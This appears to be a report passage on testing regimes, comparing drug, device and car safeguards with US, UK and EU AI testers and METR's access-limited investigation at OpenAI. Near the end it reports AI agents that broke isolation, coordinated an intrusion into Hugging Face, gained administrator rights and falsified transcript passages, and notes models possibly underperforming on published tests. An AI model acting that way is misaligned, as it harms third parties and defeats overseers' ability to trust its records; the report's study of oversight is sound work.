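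Critics of the FDA's fees worry more about the industry as a whole. The law that authorizes the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its deadlines and goals with industry representatives. If Congress failed to renew the fees, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers, so it can't easily abandon the negotiations. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, or to need severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the deadlines could have caused the problem without the fees, since an agency funded by taxes would also hurry if Congress gave it a deadline.

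The benefits of faster approval could also outweigh the harm. A team led by the economist Tomas Philipson estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the law had caused every death from drugs later withdrawn, the loss would have been about 56,000 years. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much the new drugs helped patients, but the FDA's critics would need to show large hidden harms to reverse its conclusion.

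Without industry fees, an agency would often have to be smaller. Congress decides most of the funding for NHTSA's testing each year, and the agency's 2026 budget shows that taxpayer funding can be unreliable too. Fees are safest when the law fixes the amount, the company can't choose its examiner, and the industry has no part in setting the examiner's goals. The FDA meets the first two conditions but not the third.

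### A certifier that missed a fraud

Europe's rules for breast implants were weaker. European law let makers of medical devices choose and directly pay their own certifier, a private organisation approved by a government and known as a "notified body". Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in southern France, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

PIP had approval to fill its implants with medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors visited regularly and announced their visits in advance. Before each visit, employees hid the industrial silicone and prepared records that showed only the approved gel. The auditors inspected the company's quality system and documents but did not cut open an implant to test its contents, and European law did not clearly require them to.

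French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory, found containers of the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British government review concluded in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others but found no evidence that the gel was toxic or caused cancer. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

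TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records, although it had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent, until the Paris court of appeal held in 2021 that it had. Comparing PIP's purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants it sold would have exposed the fraud without any laboratory work.

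Being paid by PIP probably made TÜV less inclined to inspect it closely, but there is no sign that TÜV knowingly helped PIP. The announced visits and lack of product tests better explain why TÜV missed the industrial silicone, and a government inspector who followed the same routine would probably have missed it too. The EU's medical device rules now require notified bodies, which manufacturers still choose and pay, to test samples and make at least one unannounced visit every five years.

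### When private testing works

Other private testers have used surprise visits for much longer. The American company UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, began in 1894 by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers, who lost money when a building burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as PIP paid TÜV. But UL's inspectors visit factories several times a year, usually unannounced, and check whether the products being made match UL's description of the one it tested. They can also take samples to retest. If the product has changed, the manufacturer may lose the right to use UL's mark, which many shops and building inspectors require.

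UL has reasons to be strict that the Gujarat auditors lacked. Its mark is valuable to its thousands of clients only if buyers trust it, so UL would risk a lot by going easy on one client. A laboratory also needs the US government's recognition before it can certify many kinds of workplace equipment, and the government audits the laboratories it recognises. Manufacturers can still deceive UL. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for millions of American homes, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval by deceptive means.

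A tester funded by the companies that pay for accidents has a simpler incentive. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side edge of a car's front hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three did well. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and ratings improved quickly.

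The IIHS then checked whether the makers had protected passengers too. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one earned the top rating again. Some makers had evidently designed for the driver's-side test. Repeating that test would not have revealed this, but the IIHS was free to change the crash and found it within a few years.

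The ratings also correspond to deaths in real crashes. The IIHS found that when another vehicle hit a car on the left, drivers of cars with its best side-crash rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with its worst. This is the institute's own research, and safer drivers may choose safer cars, although the analysis allowed for some differences between drivers. Even the IIHS accepts some test results from manufacturers, which it spot-checks. It can't order a recall, so it depends on buyers to care about its ratings and on NHTSA to act when a car doesn't meet legal requirements.

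| Safeguard | Who pays | Who selects the sample | Who sees the raw data | Who publishes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA compliance tests | Taxpayers | NHTSA, mostly from dealers and shops | NHTSA and its contractors; the maker if a product fails | NHTSA | No documented procedure for reviewing contractors' reports (2021) |
| European vaccine batch release | Manufacturers, through fees | Manufacturer | Official laboratory sees its own results and the maker's summary | Laboratory certifies the batch; few results are public | Cannot detect a danger in the approved product, such as rare blood clots |
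| FDA raw-data review | Taxpayers and manufacturers | Manufacturer runs the trials | FDA | FDA, for approved drugs | Advisers not told of invented telithromycin data (2003) |
| EU study registration | Companies pay for studies; the EU pays for the register | Company | EFSA, once the company applies | EFSA, once the company applies | Studies for abandoned products can stay hidden |
| EU verification studies | EU taxpayers | EFSA and the scientists it hires | EFSA and the scientists it hires | EFSA | Too slow and expensive for routine use |
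| FDA user fees | Manufacturers | No separate sample | FDA | FDA | Possible safety cost of deadlines (disputed) |
| European device certification before the PIP reforms | Manufacturer | Usually nobody took one | Manufacturer; the certifier saw selected records | Certifier issued a certificate | PIP's industrial silicone |
| UL certification | Manufacturer | Manufacturer at first, then UL at the factory | UL | UL lists certified products | Federal Pacific circuit breakers |
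| IIHS crash tests | Car insurers | IIHS, from dealers | IIHS | IIHS | Some makers strengthened only the side that the test hit |

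## The money, staff and powers of government AI testers

The US government's AI testers have to ask developers for unreleased models, whereas insurers can crash-test cars without asking the manufacturers. In May 2026 the testers signed agreements with three more developers. White House officials told them in June to stop publishing their assessments, but they continued testing. Britain's testers have far more money and staff but no more legal power. The European Commission gained the legal power to demand access to models in August 2026 and relies partly on hired specialists to use it.

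### The US centre up to May 2026

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. An executive order that October directed Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the detailed rules.

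The institute could not require anyone to provide a model. In 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer.

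In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to helping the industry move faster. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

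On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified facilities.

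Forty evaluations is a respectable number for a small office, but it is hard to interpret. NIST combined pre-release and post-release tests in one count and did not say how long the tests took or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

### A year without a settled leader

By the time of that announcement, CAISI had already replaced its director once that spring. In April it had hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months.

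A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still doing the director's job as well as his own.

In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in the Hindustan Times. The White House had also made CAISI take down the May announcement. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that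 CAISI was already doing.

In September another executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's officials would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two unnamed former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

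The move could give the testers influence they lacked. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the outcome depended on a contest among senior officials, advisers and business leaders, and the evaluations apparently had little effect. BRE's 2001 fire test in Britain also gave the government an alarming result that it did not use.

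The danger is that Cairncross, who told the centre to stop publishing, would now supervise some of its senior people. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could tone down findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change because the reports are unpublished.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

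Executive Order 14409, which prompted the publishing halt, created a second route for testing AI models, with the security agencies in charge. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, lead the work. They must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must also consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and other bodies.

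The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. NIST is not on this second list. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because the sentence naming the NSA director follows one about the threshold, not particular models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. That is probably right, since the order names nobody else to make the second decision.

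A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licence or a compulsory approval.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May because he did not want to slow innovation, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as a minimum for most evaluations. But the American figure is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and stay within the framework.

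The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not reach the threshold. CAISI's voluntary agreements are broader, which is a reason to keep them alongside the new process. The Congressional Research Service noted that agencies had to carry out the order with existing funds and that a developer could avoid review by declining to take part.

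The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September. That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. The public learned from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive".

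Economists' unraveling argument, that sellers disclose good results because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, can't work under these conditions. A buyer who hears nothing about a model can't tell whether the developer refused the review, received a bad report or kept quiet about a good one, and the government, which knows, isn't required to disclose it.

### The case for secrecy, and the objections

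There are good security reasons to keep some of this work classified. A public report that one model breaks into a certain kind of network more often than its rivals would help an attacker choose a tool. NSA staff also know about unfixed weaknesses in computer systems, and a realistic test may have to use those weaknesses. Developers could train a model to perform worse on a published test, much as Volkswagen designed its engines around a published driving schedule. Companies may also show the government more if they trust it to protect their trade secrets.

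Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) accepted much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American models. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because outside researchers build on it. He pointed to CAISI's work on DeepSeek, in which it had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

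Budd's example weakens the case for a complete halt. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so a report on them reveals no developer's secrets, and a hostile government could run similar tests. The centre could also have published a general finding while withholding its methods and the details of an attack. Reports said the halt would last while the administration put the order into effect. But in November, three months after the administration had finished the framework, the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing research.

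The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider with technical expertise can catch the NSA's mistakes. If the classified tests are too easy, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold and nobody outside would find out. The federation suggests that research centres with security clearance and no funding from developers could check the standard. This would preserve secrecy but add time and cost. The federation also wants public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who gain early access to a valuable product.

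Others think the secrecy is the problem. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Publishing a finding that a model gives bad medical advice, for instance, would help hospitals and patients without helping spies.

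Government testers can work closely with the security services and still publish, as they do in Britain. UK AISI's interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute has continued to release reports and testing tools, though its staff presumably leave some findings out.

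### Signs of growth in Washington

The centre extended its agreements from two developers to five in 2026, even as departures and orders from the White House suggested a steady decline. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was testing and researching as it always had. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, and many people consider the team among the strongest technical groups in Washington.

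In July, NIST also announced a new service called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Keeping the data from developers would stop them from training their models on the answers, a common problem with public benchmarks. The service measures performance, though, so it may not replace tests for dangerous abilities.

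Kratsios told lawmakers in January that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Members of Congress have drafted plans that would raise its funding to between $20 million and $100 million a year, but the centre does not have that money yet.

OpenAI has also asked the administration to strengthen the centre, although companies don't often ask for more government testing of their products. OpenAI may value the centre's skill, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian office it has worked with since 2024, because security agencies might judge a model too risky and delay its release. The Gujarat trial is a reason to treat a developer's preference for one tester over another with some caution, but such a preference does not prove that the tester is lenient.

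In September, Trump asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing," which works against these signs of growth. Logan Koepke, of the technology non-profit Upturn, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems or hiring their own evaluators. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their voluntary promises.

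### How much more Britain spends

Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had almost six times the US centre's funding. In November the Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one. The ratios differ because the two outlets counted different money, not because the US budget shrank between July and November.

Congress gives the US centre $10 million a year, the figure used by the Associated Press. Transformer's figure of about $15 million also includes half of a $10 million loan, which the centre is spending over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to the UK institute for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

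The table shows the ratio for each combination, assuming that a pound is worth about $1.33.

| British budget | US centre at $10 million | US centre at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

Transformer's "almost six times" appears to compare the older British figure with the larger American one, and the "one-eighth" appears to compare the newer British figure with the smaller American one. Neither organisation published its calculation, but these pairings closely fit both numbers. The best estimate of the ratio between what the two bodies can spend this year is 5.3. Once the loan runs out, the ratio will return to about eight unless Congress provides more money.

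These budgets don't pay for exactly the same things. UK AISI also researches ways to make AI safer and has more than £15 million for grants to outside scientists, so the gap in spending on tests alone may be smaller. On the other hand, it has priority use of public computers that would be very expensive to rent. Either way, the American government spends much less than the British government to test American companies' models. The $10 million from Congress is less than NHTSA had for its compliance tests in fiscal 2025.

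Britain's budget is less secure than the comparison makes it look. It falls by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and DSIT describes the later funding as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. The institute will probably also have more models to test, and each may need longer and more complicated tests. DSIT says it may move money between programmes, so these figures are only indicative.

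### What Britain gets for the money

UK AISI had 23 technical researchers in its early months and now reports more than 100 technical staff. Transformer estimates the institute has more than three times as many people as the US centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with attracting skilled people to government even though companies pay more. They also say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

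Some of those findings are public. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the US centre. Both bodies tested models from these companies, but developers choose what to include in the documents, and the American testers may have reported problems privately or in classified form. The British institute also publishes its own research and gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so other testers can use and check its methods.

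The institute also seems to have more influence on its government than the US testing centre has on its own. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In the US, officials outside the centre made the main decisions about Mythos and Fable.

The British institute has no right to see a model; its agreements with developers are voluntary. In September 2026, reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that his scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

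Accounts of the interruption differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan did say that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

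Britain therefore depends on both the developers and the government of the country where they are based. More money or better staff would not have restored access to Mythos 5.1. A British law might not have either, if Anthropic had to disobey either the British or the American government. But a law could at least let Britain keep the model off the British market.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British safeguards. The committee of MPs wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. Under this plan, the institute would supply technical evidence and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls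 for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Separating testing from regulation could help the institute keep its access to models, because developers now share them voluntarily and might share less with a body that could ban their products. But it could also leave the regulator without technical expertise, as in the Grenfell Tower case, where officials with power over the building rules had no fire scientists of their own. A new AI regulator would need enough expertise to understand the institute's findings.

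### The European Commission's legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission enforcement powers that the American and British testers lack. The act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

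The Commission's AI Office would normally start by asking a developer for documents, including the developer's own test results. If these do not show whether the developer is following the rules, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also do this to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The developer must then provide access to the model, which may include the source code.

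If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that wants European customers therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, even if no official ever runs a test.

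The act mainly covers models on the EU market, so the Commission's power to demand a model may be of little use before Europeans can buy it. A developer that expects a difficult evaluation can also launch outside the EU first. Britain's voluntary agreements, by contrast, let its testers see some models before release.

The Commission's technical staff are harder to count than Britain's. When it set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 people, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides testing. The Commission has also offered about €9 million in contracts for outside specialists to help evaluate particular dangers, and its hires include METR. Like NHTSA, which also hires contractors for its tests, the Commission will need staff who can judge the quality of the contractors' reports.

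It is too early to judge how the Commission uses these powers. Before a formal evaluation, it requests documents and often holds private discussions with the developer, and it does not have to announce those steps. A few months without public action are therefore not evidence that the powers are unused or that they work. The Commission's decision on whether to fine a developer that refuses access will provide clearer evidence.

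### What shrank, what grew and what never existed

The American and British testers have developed unevenly, and a single budget figure hides most of it.

| Part of testing capacity | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary $5 million a year | Cut from £66 million to £60 million, then level until 2029/30 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number; no permanent director since July 2026 | Up from 23 technical researchers to more than 100 technical staff |
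| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026 | Voluntary; reportedly interrupted in September 2026, with testing of new models under way in October |
| Publishing | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues |
| Legal power to demand a model | Never existed | Never existed |

The US centre's clearest losses in 2026 were its public reports and its stable leadership. Its budget had always been small, and it had never had more legal power. The White House could let the centre publish again within a day and at almost no cost, but only Congress can give it a permanent budget like Britain's or a right to demand models.

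The US centre's halt to publishing is more like Walkerton's unreported test results than the closure of a laboratory. The gap is smaller than at Walkerton because the centre's findings can still reach other parts of the government. But hospitals, businesses and foreign governments that use the same models no longer get the warnings, and they can't know which ones they have missed.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the centre's testing skill has declined. Having three directors in four months could easily drive good people away, but reports in July still described a strong team. The best evidence would be the quality of its recent evaluations, which the White House has told it not to publish.

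## What outside AI testers depend on developers for

Outside testers in the United States and Britain get access to unreleased models only when developers invite them, and developers set the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement their own expertise.

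### The terms of access

A developer can grant or withhold seven things that a test may need: the model before release, time, versions without safeguards, access to the model's internals, logs, computing credits and permission to publish. Most of these came up in METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. The table adds cases from other testers where METR's doesn't apply.

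| What the developer controls | Granted | Withheld or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Developers gave the US centre some unreleased models | The British institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 |
| Time | OpenAI extended METR's two days on site to six | Anthropic gave British testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Versions without safeguards | METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters | The filters got in METR's way at first |
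| Internals | METR read the agents' raw written reasoning | METR could not run the main model involved |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages | METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself |
| Computing | About $400,000 in free credits | On the first visit, METR could work at only a tenth of the speed it had on the last |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms of its work | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

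METR took no fee, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's computing. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments), and METR had six days to get through them. It managed because OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A rich non-profit could buy that much computing but not the transcripts.

Developers can also control who sees a result. Scale AI, a company that tests models, made an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute under which the government could create tests, Scale would run them, and each developer would choose whether to share its results with the institute. Scale argued that this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure. The arrangement would also let a developer withhold bad results from the government, so a firm could run ten tests and report only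 the one it passed.

The European Commission, which can require access by law, may see much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, draft EU rules extend the Commission's access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and everything the developer's own employees can use. In METR's case, a right to the same access as employees would not have been enough, because OpenAI had shut down the main model after the breach and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. A separate right to the weights might have helped.

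### A minimum standard for independent tests

Testers have tried to agree on minimum terms for calling an evaluation independent. The result is AEF-1, a standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, first issued in December 2025. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and the research organisation RAND, along with six other groups. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

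*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. The paper also calls for openness about methods.

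AEF-1 makes it harder to use the word "independent" loosely. The standard wasn't quite written for incident investigations like METR's at OpenAI, but its conditions still help to describe that work. METR had plenty of computing power but little time. It chose its own methods, but it had to agree on the questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI could cut information from the report.

The standard can't make a developer accept these conditions. A tester that insists on them may lose the work to one that doesn't, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat could lose clients. If the best-known testers all insist, developers will have fewer lenient ones to turn to. But Adan and colleagues point out that organisations with good access and equipment drafted most of the standard. A small university team could do honest work and still fail to meet it because the team can't afford the computing.

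### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues ask whether testers can get and keep such conditions. They distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

In a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were named on the final report. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, the lead ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used the lead's tools. Nothing in the public record shows that Kenya ran a model itself or could repeat the test now.

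To see how common this is, the researchers searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project from public documents. They counted a team as independent to the extent that it could choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

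| Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or outsiders and Africans together | Outsiders | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
| Africans | No models run | 2 | Assessed only for a critique and a literature review |

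Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others to run them had at most partial independence. The missing resources weren't always expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the two highly independent projects, needed about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for another study, which was led from Barcelona and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals could have afforded the card, but they did not design the study or analyse its data.

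The link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They treat a charitable grant as money the tester controls, although a foundation can decide not to renew it, but treat free computing from a company as only partly under the tester's control. This helps Sunbird, which had a grant, score higher than South Africa's Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits. Lelapa was also testing a model it had built itself, so the framework does not always measure independence from a model's maker. The twelve projects, chosen for being well documented, are also too few for statistical analysis.

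The pattern could reflect a lack of money in Africa, so the researchers also looked at richer countries. They coded the role each of ten institutes played in three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

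In all three tests, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the last two, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the last one. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of them. Canada is a rich country, so money can't be the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, and the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The records are good evidence that an institute can take part in a joint test without learning to run one, but weak evidence that anyone was shut out.

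The division of work may have affected the results. In the July 2025 exercise, automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, which had the Kiswahili speakers, did not control the scoring tool. The scoring might have been just as poor if Kenya had controlled the tool, but Kenyan staff could have corrected it themselves.

METR has far more money and skilled staff than any of the African projects, but its position at OpenAI was similar to theirs. It designed its own analysis but depended on someone else for nearly everything the analysis used.

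### What METR could check in OpenAI's records

The records let METR establish what the agents did and the reasons they gave. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR could also test whether the records were complete. On its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent writing each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

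Other outside testers could use this method without any control over a company's systems, as long as the company provides two sets of records that should match. Both sets came from OpenAI, however, and a company that removed the same agents from both would pass the check. METR saw no sign of this, but it had to rely partly on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts.

METR could not find out what the main model, which produced about 90% of the 1,196 transcripts, would have done in other circumstances, because it had no way to run the model. The agreement also ruled out that question. It listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, but left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone and whether the company's own investigation was sound. Some of the omitted questions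 would be the most useful ones for a regulator deciding whether a similar model is safe to release.

The agents themselves made the records less trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found small passages that agents had falsified. OpenAI also said that agents had gained administrator rights over a relevant system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted any messages but could not rule it out. METR therefore had to consider tampering by the product as well as by the company's staff, a problem that the inspectors who exposed Industrial Bio-Test did not face.

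METR also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. Agents running on the same model had used the message board. METR noticed that Sol often accepted the agents' view of events uncritically, and in one case Sol failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

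A less visible pressure came from METR's need for future access. METR wrote that it knew while drafting its report that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It said this had affected some of its judgment calls but that it stood by its conclusions. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who had to think about next year's fee, METR takes no fees from developers, but it does need them to keep inviting it.

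Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the terms mattered. One objected that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR again. Another replied that OpenAI had let METR return twice when the data proved too limited. The critic is right about the terms, but the report is still much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because it contains findings that reflect badly on the company and discloses which questions METR wasn't allowed to answer.

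All of this required logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to record such incidents systematically. If a developer kept poor records, an investigator could have little to examine even with the developer's full cooperation.

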